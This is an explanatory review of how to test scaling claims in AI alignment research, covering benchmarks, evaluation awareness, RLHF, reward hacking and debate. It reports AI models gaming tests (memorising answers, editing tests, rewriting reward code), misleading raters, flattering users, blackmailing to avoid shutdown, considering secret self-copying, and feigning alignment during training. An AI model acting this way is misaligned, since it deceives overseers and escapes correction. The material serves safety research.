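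*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends working on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal for future ones. It also warns that people can optimise a proxy until it stops tracking the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception completely.

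### Check 3: Is there a simple baseline?

A score means little until we know what a trivial method would get. R-Judge, another of the four benchmarks, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the current version, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, and 52.7% of its alarms are correct, so it scores

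2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

A program that always answers "unsafe" outscores five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702. On balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, the program gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

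The baseline also has to be strong. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and tried to predict how this would change the models' adherence to other values. Predictions from verbal descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual changes, against 0.45 for the best methods that used the models' internal activity. This comparison overstates the advantage of using internal activity, because comparing examples of the behaviour that each value recommends, which doesn't require access to the model's internals, already worked much better than comparing descriptions. The internal methods still predicted the changes better than this stronger baseline did, but by a smaller margin.

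Google DeepMind's team now starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. It has cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a small number of readable features, partly because simpler methods did as well or better on several tasks.

### Check 4: Does the safety score merely follow general capability?

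Larger models do better at most tasks, including many in safety benchmarks. If a developer trains a larger model and adds a new safety method at the same time, the size alone may explain a better safety score. Checking for this catches cases where the method gets credit for the model's general improvement.

Ren and colleagues measured how common the problem was in 2024. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score, and on training compute where they had an estimate, with their ranking on each safety benchmark:

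| Safety goal | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Responses that people prefer | LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
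| Coping with deliberately difficult text | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% | −91.1% |

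For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, about half of the safety benchmarks were hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains on such benchmarks as progress in safety. Sycophancy got worse in more capable models, an example of inverse scaling. The figure for bioweapons partly follows from the scoring rule, because a model scores higher by knowing less.

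The improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, that is evidence that still larger ones will repeat even fewer. But to show that a particular training method helped, researchers need to compare models of equal capability with and without it. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scale won't solve. This is good advice as long as the correlations continue at higher capability, so the first check applies to it too.

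*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which has the same first author as *Safetywashing*, tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question, which is taken as its belief, with its answer under pressure to say something else. A model counts as lying if it contradicts its own belief, but not if it sincerely repeats a mistake. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (+87.3%) and negatively with honesty under pressure (−59.9%).

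The 2026 evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary agent tasks, +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they extended the last two comparisons to about 40 models, the correlations were +0.34 and −0.16. Models with similar general knowledge but different developers also had different safety scores. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) covers 37 alignment behaviours and finds that models that do well on some tend to do well on the others, which suggests a general alignment factor. This is hard to reconcile with the weak agreement between the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared. The results may differ because *Pressure Reveals Character* measures every behaviour within a single framework, so quirks of the test could affect all the scores in the same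 way.

### Check 5: Does the gap between two conditions widen or narrow?

An average can improve while the cases that matter most fall behind. To measure this, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, start from the usual assumption that error falls as a power law when compute, F, grows:

E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here α sets the initial error and β the speed of improvement. Instead of studying one such curve, they divide the error in the condition of interest by the error in a baseline condition. The ratio is also a power law:

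G(F) = γF^(Δβ)

The constant γ reflects the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the other condition's. The gap narrows with scale if Δβ is negative and widens if Δβ is positive, even if both conditions are improving.

Suppose an AI makes mistakes on tasks that people can check and on tasks that they can't. With invented numbers:

| | Today | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute |
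|---|---|---|---|
| Error on tasks people can check | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Error on tasks people can't check | 30% | 6% | 1.2% |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

Both errors and the percentage-point difference between them fall quickly, but the ratio of the two errors doubles at each step (Δβ ≈ 0.15). An estimate of the overall error based on the checkable tasks would therefore be wrong by a growing factor, which the fifth check detects.

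Held and colleagues trained 255 small models to see which performance gaps close with scale. On one training dataset, the models' loss (a measure of prediction error) was 29% higher in the humanities than in science and mathematics at the smallest scale. With 100 times the compute, the difference was within 5%. The gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English but widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. Among AI risks, behaviours related to capability and influence became more common with scale, but adversarial behaviours did not.

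A relative law depends on the same assumptions as an ordinary one, including that the range of scales is wide enough and that the test works consistently across it. Held and colleagues recommend interpreting the direction of Δβ only when it is statistically significant. Their largest runs used 10²⁰ calculations, far below the scale of a frontier model, so their method is more useful to an auditor than the slopes they measured.

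### Check 6: Does the test get worse as the model gets better?

A stronger model may behave well in a test because it is better at recognising that it is being tested. This happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test with 100 artificial scenarios that tempted a model to do something wrong. In one, the model could use a maintenance window to delete evidence of its misconduct, without leaving a log, before a compliance scan found it. The previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test.

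Anthropic's researchers then tried to find out how much of the good behaviour depended on this:

1. They looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent being tested or reading fiction. Some came from SAEs. They found others by comparing the activity for two short prompts, one describing an AI in a test and the other an AI in a real conversation.
2. They suppressed one pattern at a time while the model responded to the scenarios.
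3. As a control, they suppressed ten random SAE features with the same strength.

Suppressing any of the chosen patterns made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing the most effective ones raised misbehaviour from 0% to 8–9%, while most of the others raised it to between 1% and 5%, or not at all. The random features produced no misbehaviour, so the effect probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

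Google DeepMind's team describes this as a fall to 0% followed by a return to roughly 8%, but goes too far in concluding that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness, not alignment. Sonnet 4.5 does seem to have been better behaved than its predecessor, though less so than the original scores suggested. In a test of research sabotage, it recognised the test every time, yet suppressing that awareness raised its misbehaviour to only a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test of financial crimes, it mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and suppression caused no misbehaviour.

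The 8% isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour either. It was the highest result from many attempts, and suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning or directly weakened its ethical behaviour. The true rate could also be higher, because nobody knows whether suppression removed all the awareness.

Outside observers disagreed about how worried to be. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi argued that awareness wasn't the main cause, because the model also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use and that it had no way to recognise as tests.

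In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike similarly thinks evaluation awareness played a minor role in Anthropic's overall progress during 2025. His best evidence is Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic found and removed a training dataset that had caused a lot of awareness. The resulting model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding most of the bad behaviour, reducing it should have made the results worse.

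This is a good argument, but Leike also mentions that agentic misalignment, such as blackmail by an AI agent, has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5, and that figure deserves less weight. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results from an expanded set of such scenarios. Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had often recognised them as tests, and Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent real situations.

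Researchers in 2026 still disagreed about whether evaluation awareness grows with capability. Besides Manek's results, the evidence includes *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, in which Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to tell test conversations from real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Scores rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) added between 0.05 and 0.17. Some of this apparent awareness was only sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format and purpose of the prompts separately, one Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

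None of these studies covers the strongest models, where the problem matters most. But like Anthropic's experience, they suggest that training affects a model's awareness of being tested more than size does. Sonnet 4.5's awareness grew during the later stages of its training, and Opus 4.5's fell when Anthropic removed one dataset. So an auditor can't predict the next model's awareness from its size, and shouldn't assume that a test that worked on the last model will work on the next. A result of 0% misbehaviour should come with how often the model recognised the test, and ideally with a second result after an attempt to suppress that awareness.

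### From the test to an agent at work

Even if a model doesn't recognise a test, it may behave differently in real work. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do. It counts ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI among these. Anyone who draws conclusions about an AI agent from such a test assumes that behaviour carries over from the tested situations to new ones, and from a bare model to an agent, which is a model inside software that gives it tools and a way to act.

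For example, a questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to find out about the replacement for itself, perhaps from an email about a routine upgrade in a workspace full of unrelated documents. It would also have to notice, without being asked, that it could copy itself, and then carry out a series of commands, reacting to the result of each. A questionnaire answer is therefore useful only if the model can accurately predict what it would do under these very different conditions, and reports this honestly.

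Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young admit that their evidence is preliminary and that the second leap might be safe. Testing complete agents shortens that leap but doesn't remove it if developers later give the model different tools. The first leap remains in almost any test, because no one can try every situation in advance.

### Holding out whole measures

Machine-learning researchers routinely keep some examples out of training to test whether a model can handle new ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes keeping out whole measures as well. Suppose two self-driving systems learn to imitate human drivers. System A predicts ordinary driving slightly better than system B, but is much worse at avoiding rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, A gets the better average score. A separate measure of collisions in hazardous situations will reveal the problem,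 but holding out more examples of the same kind won't.

In their scheme, each requirement consists of a way to measure errors, a set of situations and a maximum acceptable error. Developers train on some requirements and test on others, and then calculate what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the mis-alignment gap:

gap = average violation across all requirements − average violation across the training requirements

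A requirement's violation is the square of the amount by which the error exceeds the acceptable maximum, so doing very well on one requirement can't compensate for failing another. A large positive gap means the training results make the system look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the violations in training are also small, because a system that fails equally badly everywhere has a small gap too.

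If errors are scored from 0 to 1, the method's simplest estimator needs 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples, according to its formula, to measure the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Few developers could write that many meaningful requirements for a goal such as honesty.

The held-out requirements also have to differ from the training ones in ways that matter, which is hard to judge. Liu and colleagues found that descriptions of two values were almost no help in predicting whether training on one would change the other. A measure whose name sounds unrelated may repeat the training test in another form.

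Finally, the guarantee covers only the collection that the requirements come from, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a collection that captures what people want. This is a particular problem for scaling claims because people may not anticipate a requirement that starts to matter only when models gain a new ability. If the collection lacks that requirement, testing more requirements from it won't reveal the failure.

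## Training from human feedback

To apply RLHF, developers usually start with a model that can already follow instructions, and then take three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
2. They train a reward model to predict the choices. It gives any answer a number.
3. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model until its answers get higher numbers, often with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

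Developers need the reward model because people are too slow and expensive to read every answer during training. In the usual version, the difference between two scores sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73%, and a three-point lead means 95%.

Developers can also use the reward model without any further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n applies more optimisation pressure, because a wider search is more likely to turn up an answer that the reward model overrates.

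The scaling claim is that developers can keep applying RLHF to more capable models, and push harder, and the models will keep behaving better. It has failed if scores or approval go up while real quality stalls or falls. The claim needs three assumptions:

- Raters can tell good work from bad, even when a model has learned what pleases them.
- The reward model survives optimisation, so that answers with higher scores really are better.
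- Good behaviour carries over to cases that nobody checks.

### How far developers can push a reward model

The classic measurements of how true quality changes as optimisation increases come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

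They also needed a measure of how far a language model had moved from its starting point, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the log of the new model's probability divided by the old model's. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the old model says yes and no equally often and the new one always says yes, it is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, it is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.

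With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple laws described the gain in gold score, R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here a reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and b how quickly the harm builds up. Both are fitted numbers, and they differ between the two methods. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.2 as an illustration, best-of-n gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in true quality (R) |
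|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| about 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. It predicted a fall, even though the curve was levelling off at 1,000 answers and someone who stopped there might have expected it to stay level. Few claims about scale in alignment have passed an advance test like this.

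Gao and colleagues expected larger language models to exploit the reward model faster, but didn't find this. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the predicted and true scores was nearly the same. This is encouraging for RLHF, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Penalising drift from the original model, a common safeguard, did worse than expected. It gave no measurable improvement over stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their training settings.

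These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the laws might break down for models that could. The gold model's scores are also correct by definition, whereas rater error is one of the main problems with human feedback. The laws therefore describe how a reward model departs from the raters' judgments, but don't cover errors in those judgments.

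Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise in some experiments, but a larger model isn't always harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of good answers and answers designed to exploit the models. On average, each model scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack. One 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time when the attack was "hedge stripping", or removing expressions of uncertainty. The eight models come from different families with different training, so this isn't a clean test of size, but it does show that size can matter less than other choices.

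### What a million comparisons buy

If the reward model is the weak point, the obvious remedy is more human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much this helps. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. They found that

gain grows roughly as √(the smaller of log M and K)

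The reasoning is like choosing the best item from a random pile. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly with m. Allowing more optimisation than the comparisons can support (K above log M) adds nothing and risks overoptimisation.

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Doubling the ceiling from there would require quadrupling log M, which means a million to the fourth power, or 10²⁴, comparisons, more than anyone will collect.

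The experimental support is good but not decisive. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a law using log M instead of its square root fitted about as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%. If gains were proportional to log M, the same thousandfold increase would double them. The square root fitted better for their two larger reward models. They have not tested the law with human raters.

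Developers may also be able to get around the ceiling. The theory assumes that they pick the pairs without knowing anything about which answers are good, but in practice they can collect new comparisons on the improved model's own answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement d into k such rounds would add b × d × log k to the gain under their reinforcement learning law. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which they hadn't checked, and the gain can't keep growing for ever. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants to push RLHF further should spread the rating budget over several rounds. The new comparisons also need raters who can judge the improved model's answers.

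### When raters reward the wrong thing

Many people prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will reward that agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when training makes sycophancy worse. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales, where β is the optimisation pressure. Sycophancy increases if answers that agree with a user's false belief have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than answers that correct it.

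That average depends heavily on a few extreme answers, so small tests can mislead. Suppose that a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% get 0, but 1% are charming enough to get 5. Corrections get a much higher reward on average, and training at β = 1 reduces agreement slightly, to 28%. At β = 2, however, the charming answers raise agreement to 93%. These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. A developer can therefore see sycophancy fall under light optimisation and still get much more of it under stronger optimisation.

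The analysis also offers some hope, because if a model almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with, training has very little to amplify. More knowledgeable models might therefore be less vulnerable on questions of fact, provided that the user's opinion doesn't change their answers.

Something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and trial users seemed to like the update. OpenAI had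 no release test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the evaluations and the user trial, and began to withdraw it three days later.

The failure was visible, and OpenAI fixed it quickly. But users' approval was part of the problem, so measuring more approval would not have caught the failure.

### The experiment on misled raters

RLHF could teach models to make wrong answers look right, which would be worse than flattery because flattery is easy to spot once someone looks for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Then 35 people with reading experience judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the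 chance to run them.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong work that raters accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. They had learned to invent convincing quotations and statistics, and to write tangled programs that passed the raters' simple tests.

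Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each passage so short that, in 86–88% of cases, too little remained to work out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model could learn only to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and used a newer model with room for the whole passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking didn't return when they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, though accuracy then barely rose above chance.

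The retest covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. The programs had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the prompts cut short. The critique does not change the finding that raters accepted more wrong answers. Under time pressure, people are easier to fool when a model has been trained on persuasion alone. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. If anything, the retest suggests that models learn to give correct answers when that is possible and the reward model has access to the evidence.

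That condition will get harder to meet. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) notes that thoroughly reviewing a single conversation can take extensive research, and that people often need AI assistance to do it. Its annotators were two AI models, which worked well partly because they were much more capable than the models whose conversations they reviewed. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use as an annotator.

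### Do stronger models hack rewards more?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 reached different conclusions about the common claim that reward hacking gets worse as models improve, mostly because they measured different things.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the agents differed mainly on the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden pass rates, but the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Instead of writing a compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test answers.

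An agent that honestly tries to build a database but gets the details wrong also has a gap, so some of the improvement in stronger models may come from greater ordinary competence. Project size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the worst gaps. Even so, if code size grew in proportion to working time, moving from 27-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks would add about 22 points to the gap, and the stronger model would have to improve by that much to keep the gap from growing.

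*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used a stricter definition. The study gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder with the test files, and looked for agents that wrote the expected answers into their code or edited the tests. It found no significant trend over time across all models, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. The type of problem made more difference. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its code for about one of the 145 ordinary problems, but for four of the nine whose tests rejected valid solutions, so that honest work was often bound to fail.

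In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, so that software could record every use. In most cases, models hacked more when the games were harder. Telling models not to hack reduced the hacking but didn't stop it. Across the 12 models in their main table, average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Hack rates had little relation to skill, measured by how often a model won without hacking. The correlation works out at about 0.33, and falls to 0.08 without the weakest model.

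None of these studies controls how the models were trained. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does, because it trained four sizes of one image-reading model on the same automated rewards. With a crude reward that favoured refusing to answer, the share of outputs that showed reward hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 19.1% at 8 billion, but only to 18.3% at 32 billion. At the largest size, 54.9% of outputs were still worse than before reinforcement learning. At 4 billion parameters, a better reward that also checked the answers cut hacking from 33.2% to 16.6%, about as much as keeping the crude reward and doubling the model's size, which cut it to 19.1%.

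Other training experiments had the opposite result. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked its reward 8% of the time, but models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so 45–50% of the time.

Most of this could be explained if a model tends to hack when it can find the shortcut but not the honest solution. Very weak models find neither, somewhat stronger ones find only the shortcut, and better ones can often do the task properly. If so, hacking depends on how hard the task is for the model, and a fixed benchmark would overstate progress because users give stronger models harder work. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule this out for their results. An experiment that made tasks harder as models improved would help settle the question.

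### What the 2025 models showed

The remaining assumption is that good behaviour carries over. The most optimistic evidence is Leike's account, in *Alignment is not solved*, of what happened at Anthropic as developers greatly increased reinforcement learning. The early results worried him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception, and most of the early models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In early 2025 he described his concerns in an internal memo that he says "didn't age well".

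Anthropic's automated audits recorded an improvement in alignment in 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models became more aligned around the same time. Leike was most impressed by how little it took. His team reached a near-zero rate of agentic misalignment by making some examples of good behaviour, some reinforcement learning prompts and some artificial data for the reward model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested makes that rate less certain.

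This is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning must produce models that developers can't correct. But it comes from a developer assessing its own models, it stops in January 2026, and the fixes combined RLHF with other training. Leike also reports a disappointment that bears directly on carry-over. His team spent much of 2025 on oversight for hard, "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, and made little progress, and they don't really know why.

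In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned and that developers can train away problems they can easily detect. But he argues that the problems seen so far were the easy versions. The misaligned models of 2025 wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly and believed invented scenarios were real. Developers could see what was wrong, change the training and check whether the change had worked, but this doesn't show what will happen when they can't check.

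He also gives a reason to expect more concealment. A language model can imitate many characters, and training strengthens whichever one gets the most reward. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligent AI, so training favours characters from fiction, including villains who are easy to recognise. As models improve, superintelligent characters start to get more reward, and a misaligned one would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

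Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company:

1. These tasks are valuable, so developers will train on them, and they reward gathering resources and influence.
2. Doing them well requires pursuing goals consistently over a long time, so enough of this training produces an agent that does.
3. Most such agents would want to keep their goals, and would pretend to be aligned during training in order to do so.
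4. An agent that pretends well gets full reward, so training no longer corrects its goals, and they can be or become anything.

At the start of 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from long-horizon training at 20–25%, from misaligned characters at 10–15%, and from misalignment caused by pre-training (learning to predict text) alone at 5–10%. He has since lowered the pre-training figure to 1–5%, because large predictive models have not turned into agents with goals of their own. He still considers long-horizon training the most concerning, and says developers haven't yet done enough of it to find out whether it causes such a problem.

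Step 3 needs the most support. It assumes that the agent settles on the wrong goals before training has taught it the right goals, and that it cares enough about the distant future to protect the wrong ones. An agent that cared only about finishing its current task would have little reason to pretend to share its trainers' goals. Hubinger wants researchers to test the argument by deliberately building small models that learn to pretend in this way. If step 3 is right, RLHF would be a poor remedy once the agent had started pretending, because the agent would give raters the answers they wanted.

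Leike and Hubinger disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Leike also expects trouble once people can't follow what a model is doing, but he is more hopeful because he thinks a trustworthy automated researcher can arrive before then.

There is some evidence that bad behaviour learned on one task can carry over to others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat. In less than 1% of attempts, the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, which no one had trained them to do. Further training reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The main uncertainty is that, as the review notes, such a series of tasks might never arise naturally.

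Good behaviour in one situation may carry over to others less than developers would like. In Roth and colleagues' games, OpenAI's o3 used hidden solutions 29% of the time but never read its opponent's secret instructions when it had the chance. GLM-5.1 used the solutions 10% of the time and read the instructions 60% of the time. A developer who tested either model on only one of these temptations would have badly misjudged how it would respond to the other.

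### Verdicts on RLHF

The verdicts depend on how much each part of the claim promises:

| Assumption | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Quick approval from users stays a good guide when developers train on it | Failed, with GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Raters | Careful raters can judge work that they understand, given enough time and information | Held within the tested range |
| Raters | Raters can judge work that they can't follow | Untested |
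| Reward model | A fixed reward model stays a safe target however hard developers push | Failed |
| Reward model | Developers can predict where the gains will stop | Held within the tested range, with a gold model in place of people |
| Reward model | Stronger models hack less even when their tasks get harder too | Untested |
| Carry-over | Simple training fixes remove misbehaviour that people can detect | Held within the tested range, up to January 2026 |
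| Carry-over | Good behaviour extends to cases that nobody can check | Untested |

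## Debate

RLHF helps least when raters can't follow the work they are rating. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for such work. Two AIs state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the winner, and training rewards that AI at the other's expense. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

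The scaling claim for debate is that honest answers will keep winning as the debaters improve, even if the judge doesn't. If this is true, the judge doesn't need to be as capable as the debaters. The claim fails if a debater can reliably win with a false answer.

### The theorem

Irving and colleagues support the claim with a limit argument from complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a computer needs as problems get bigger. A polynomial-time judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. Some of these questions, such as who would win a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, seem to need an astronomical number of steps.

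The theorem is that, with optimal play, a debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. The proof is short because complexity theorists had already shown how to rewrite any such question, q, in this form:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

The question can be treated as a debate in which an easy check H is the judge. The first debater makes an opening statement x₀, the opponent replies with x₁, the first debater answers with x₂, and so on. The first debater wins if H comes out true at the end. The answer to the question is yes exactly when the first debater can force a win, whatever the opponent replies.

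In a small example adapted from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes there are below 16. The correct answer is six, but Alice says seven.

1. Alice has to split the range in two, and claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second half, which contains only 11 and 13.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges 12 to 15.
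3. Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges 14–15.
4. Alice says that 14 isn't prime but 15 is. Bob challenges 15, and the judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5.

Alice's numbers must add up to the previous claim, so if the total is false, at least one of the parts must be false too. Doubling the range adds only one round. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would take about 330 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number for primality. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need around 10⁵⁰ steps for the same range.

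Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". To apply to real AI systems, the argument needs three things:

- Both debaters play close to optimally. If Bob had challenged the numbers below 8 in the first round, Alice would have won with a false total.
- The judge is right about the final step. If the judge thinks 15 is prime, training rewards Alice for lying.
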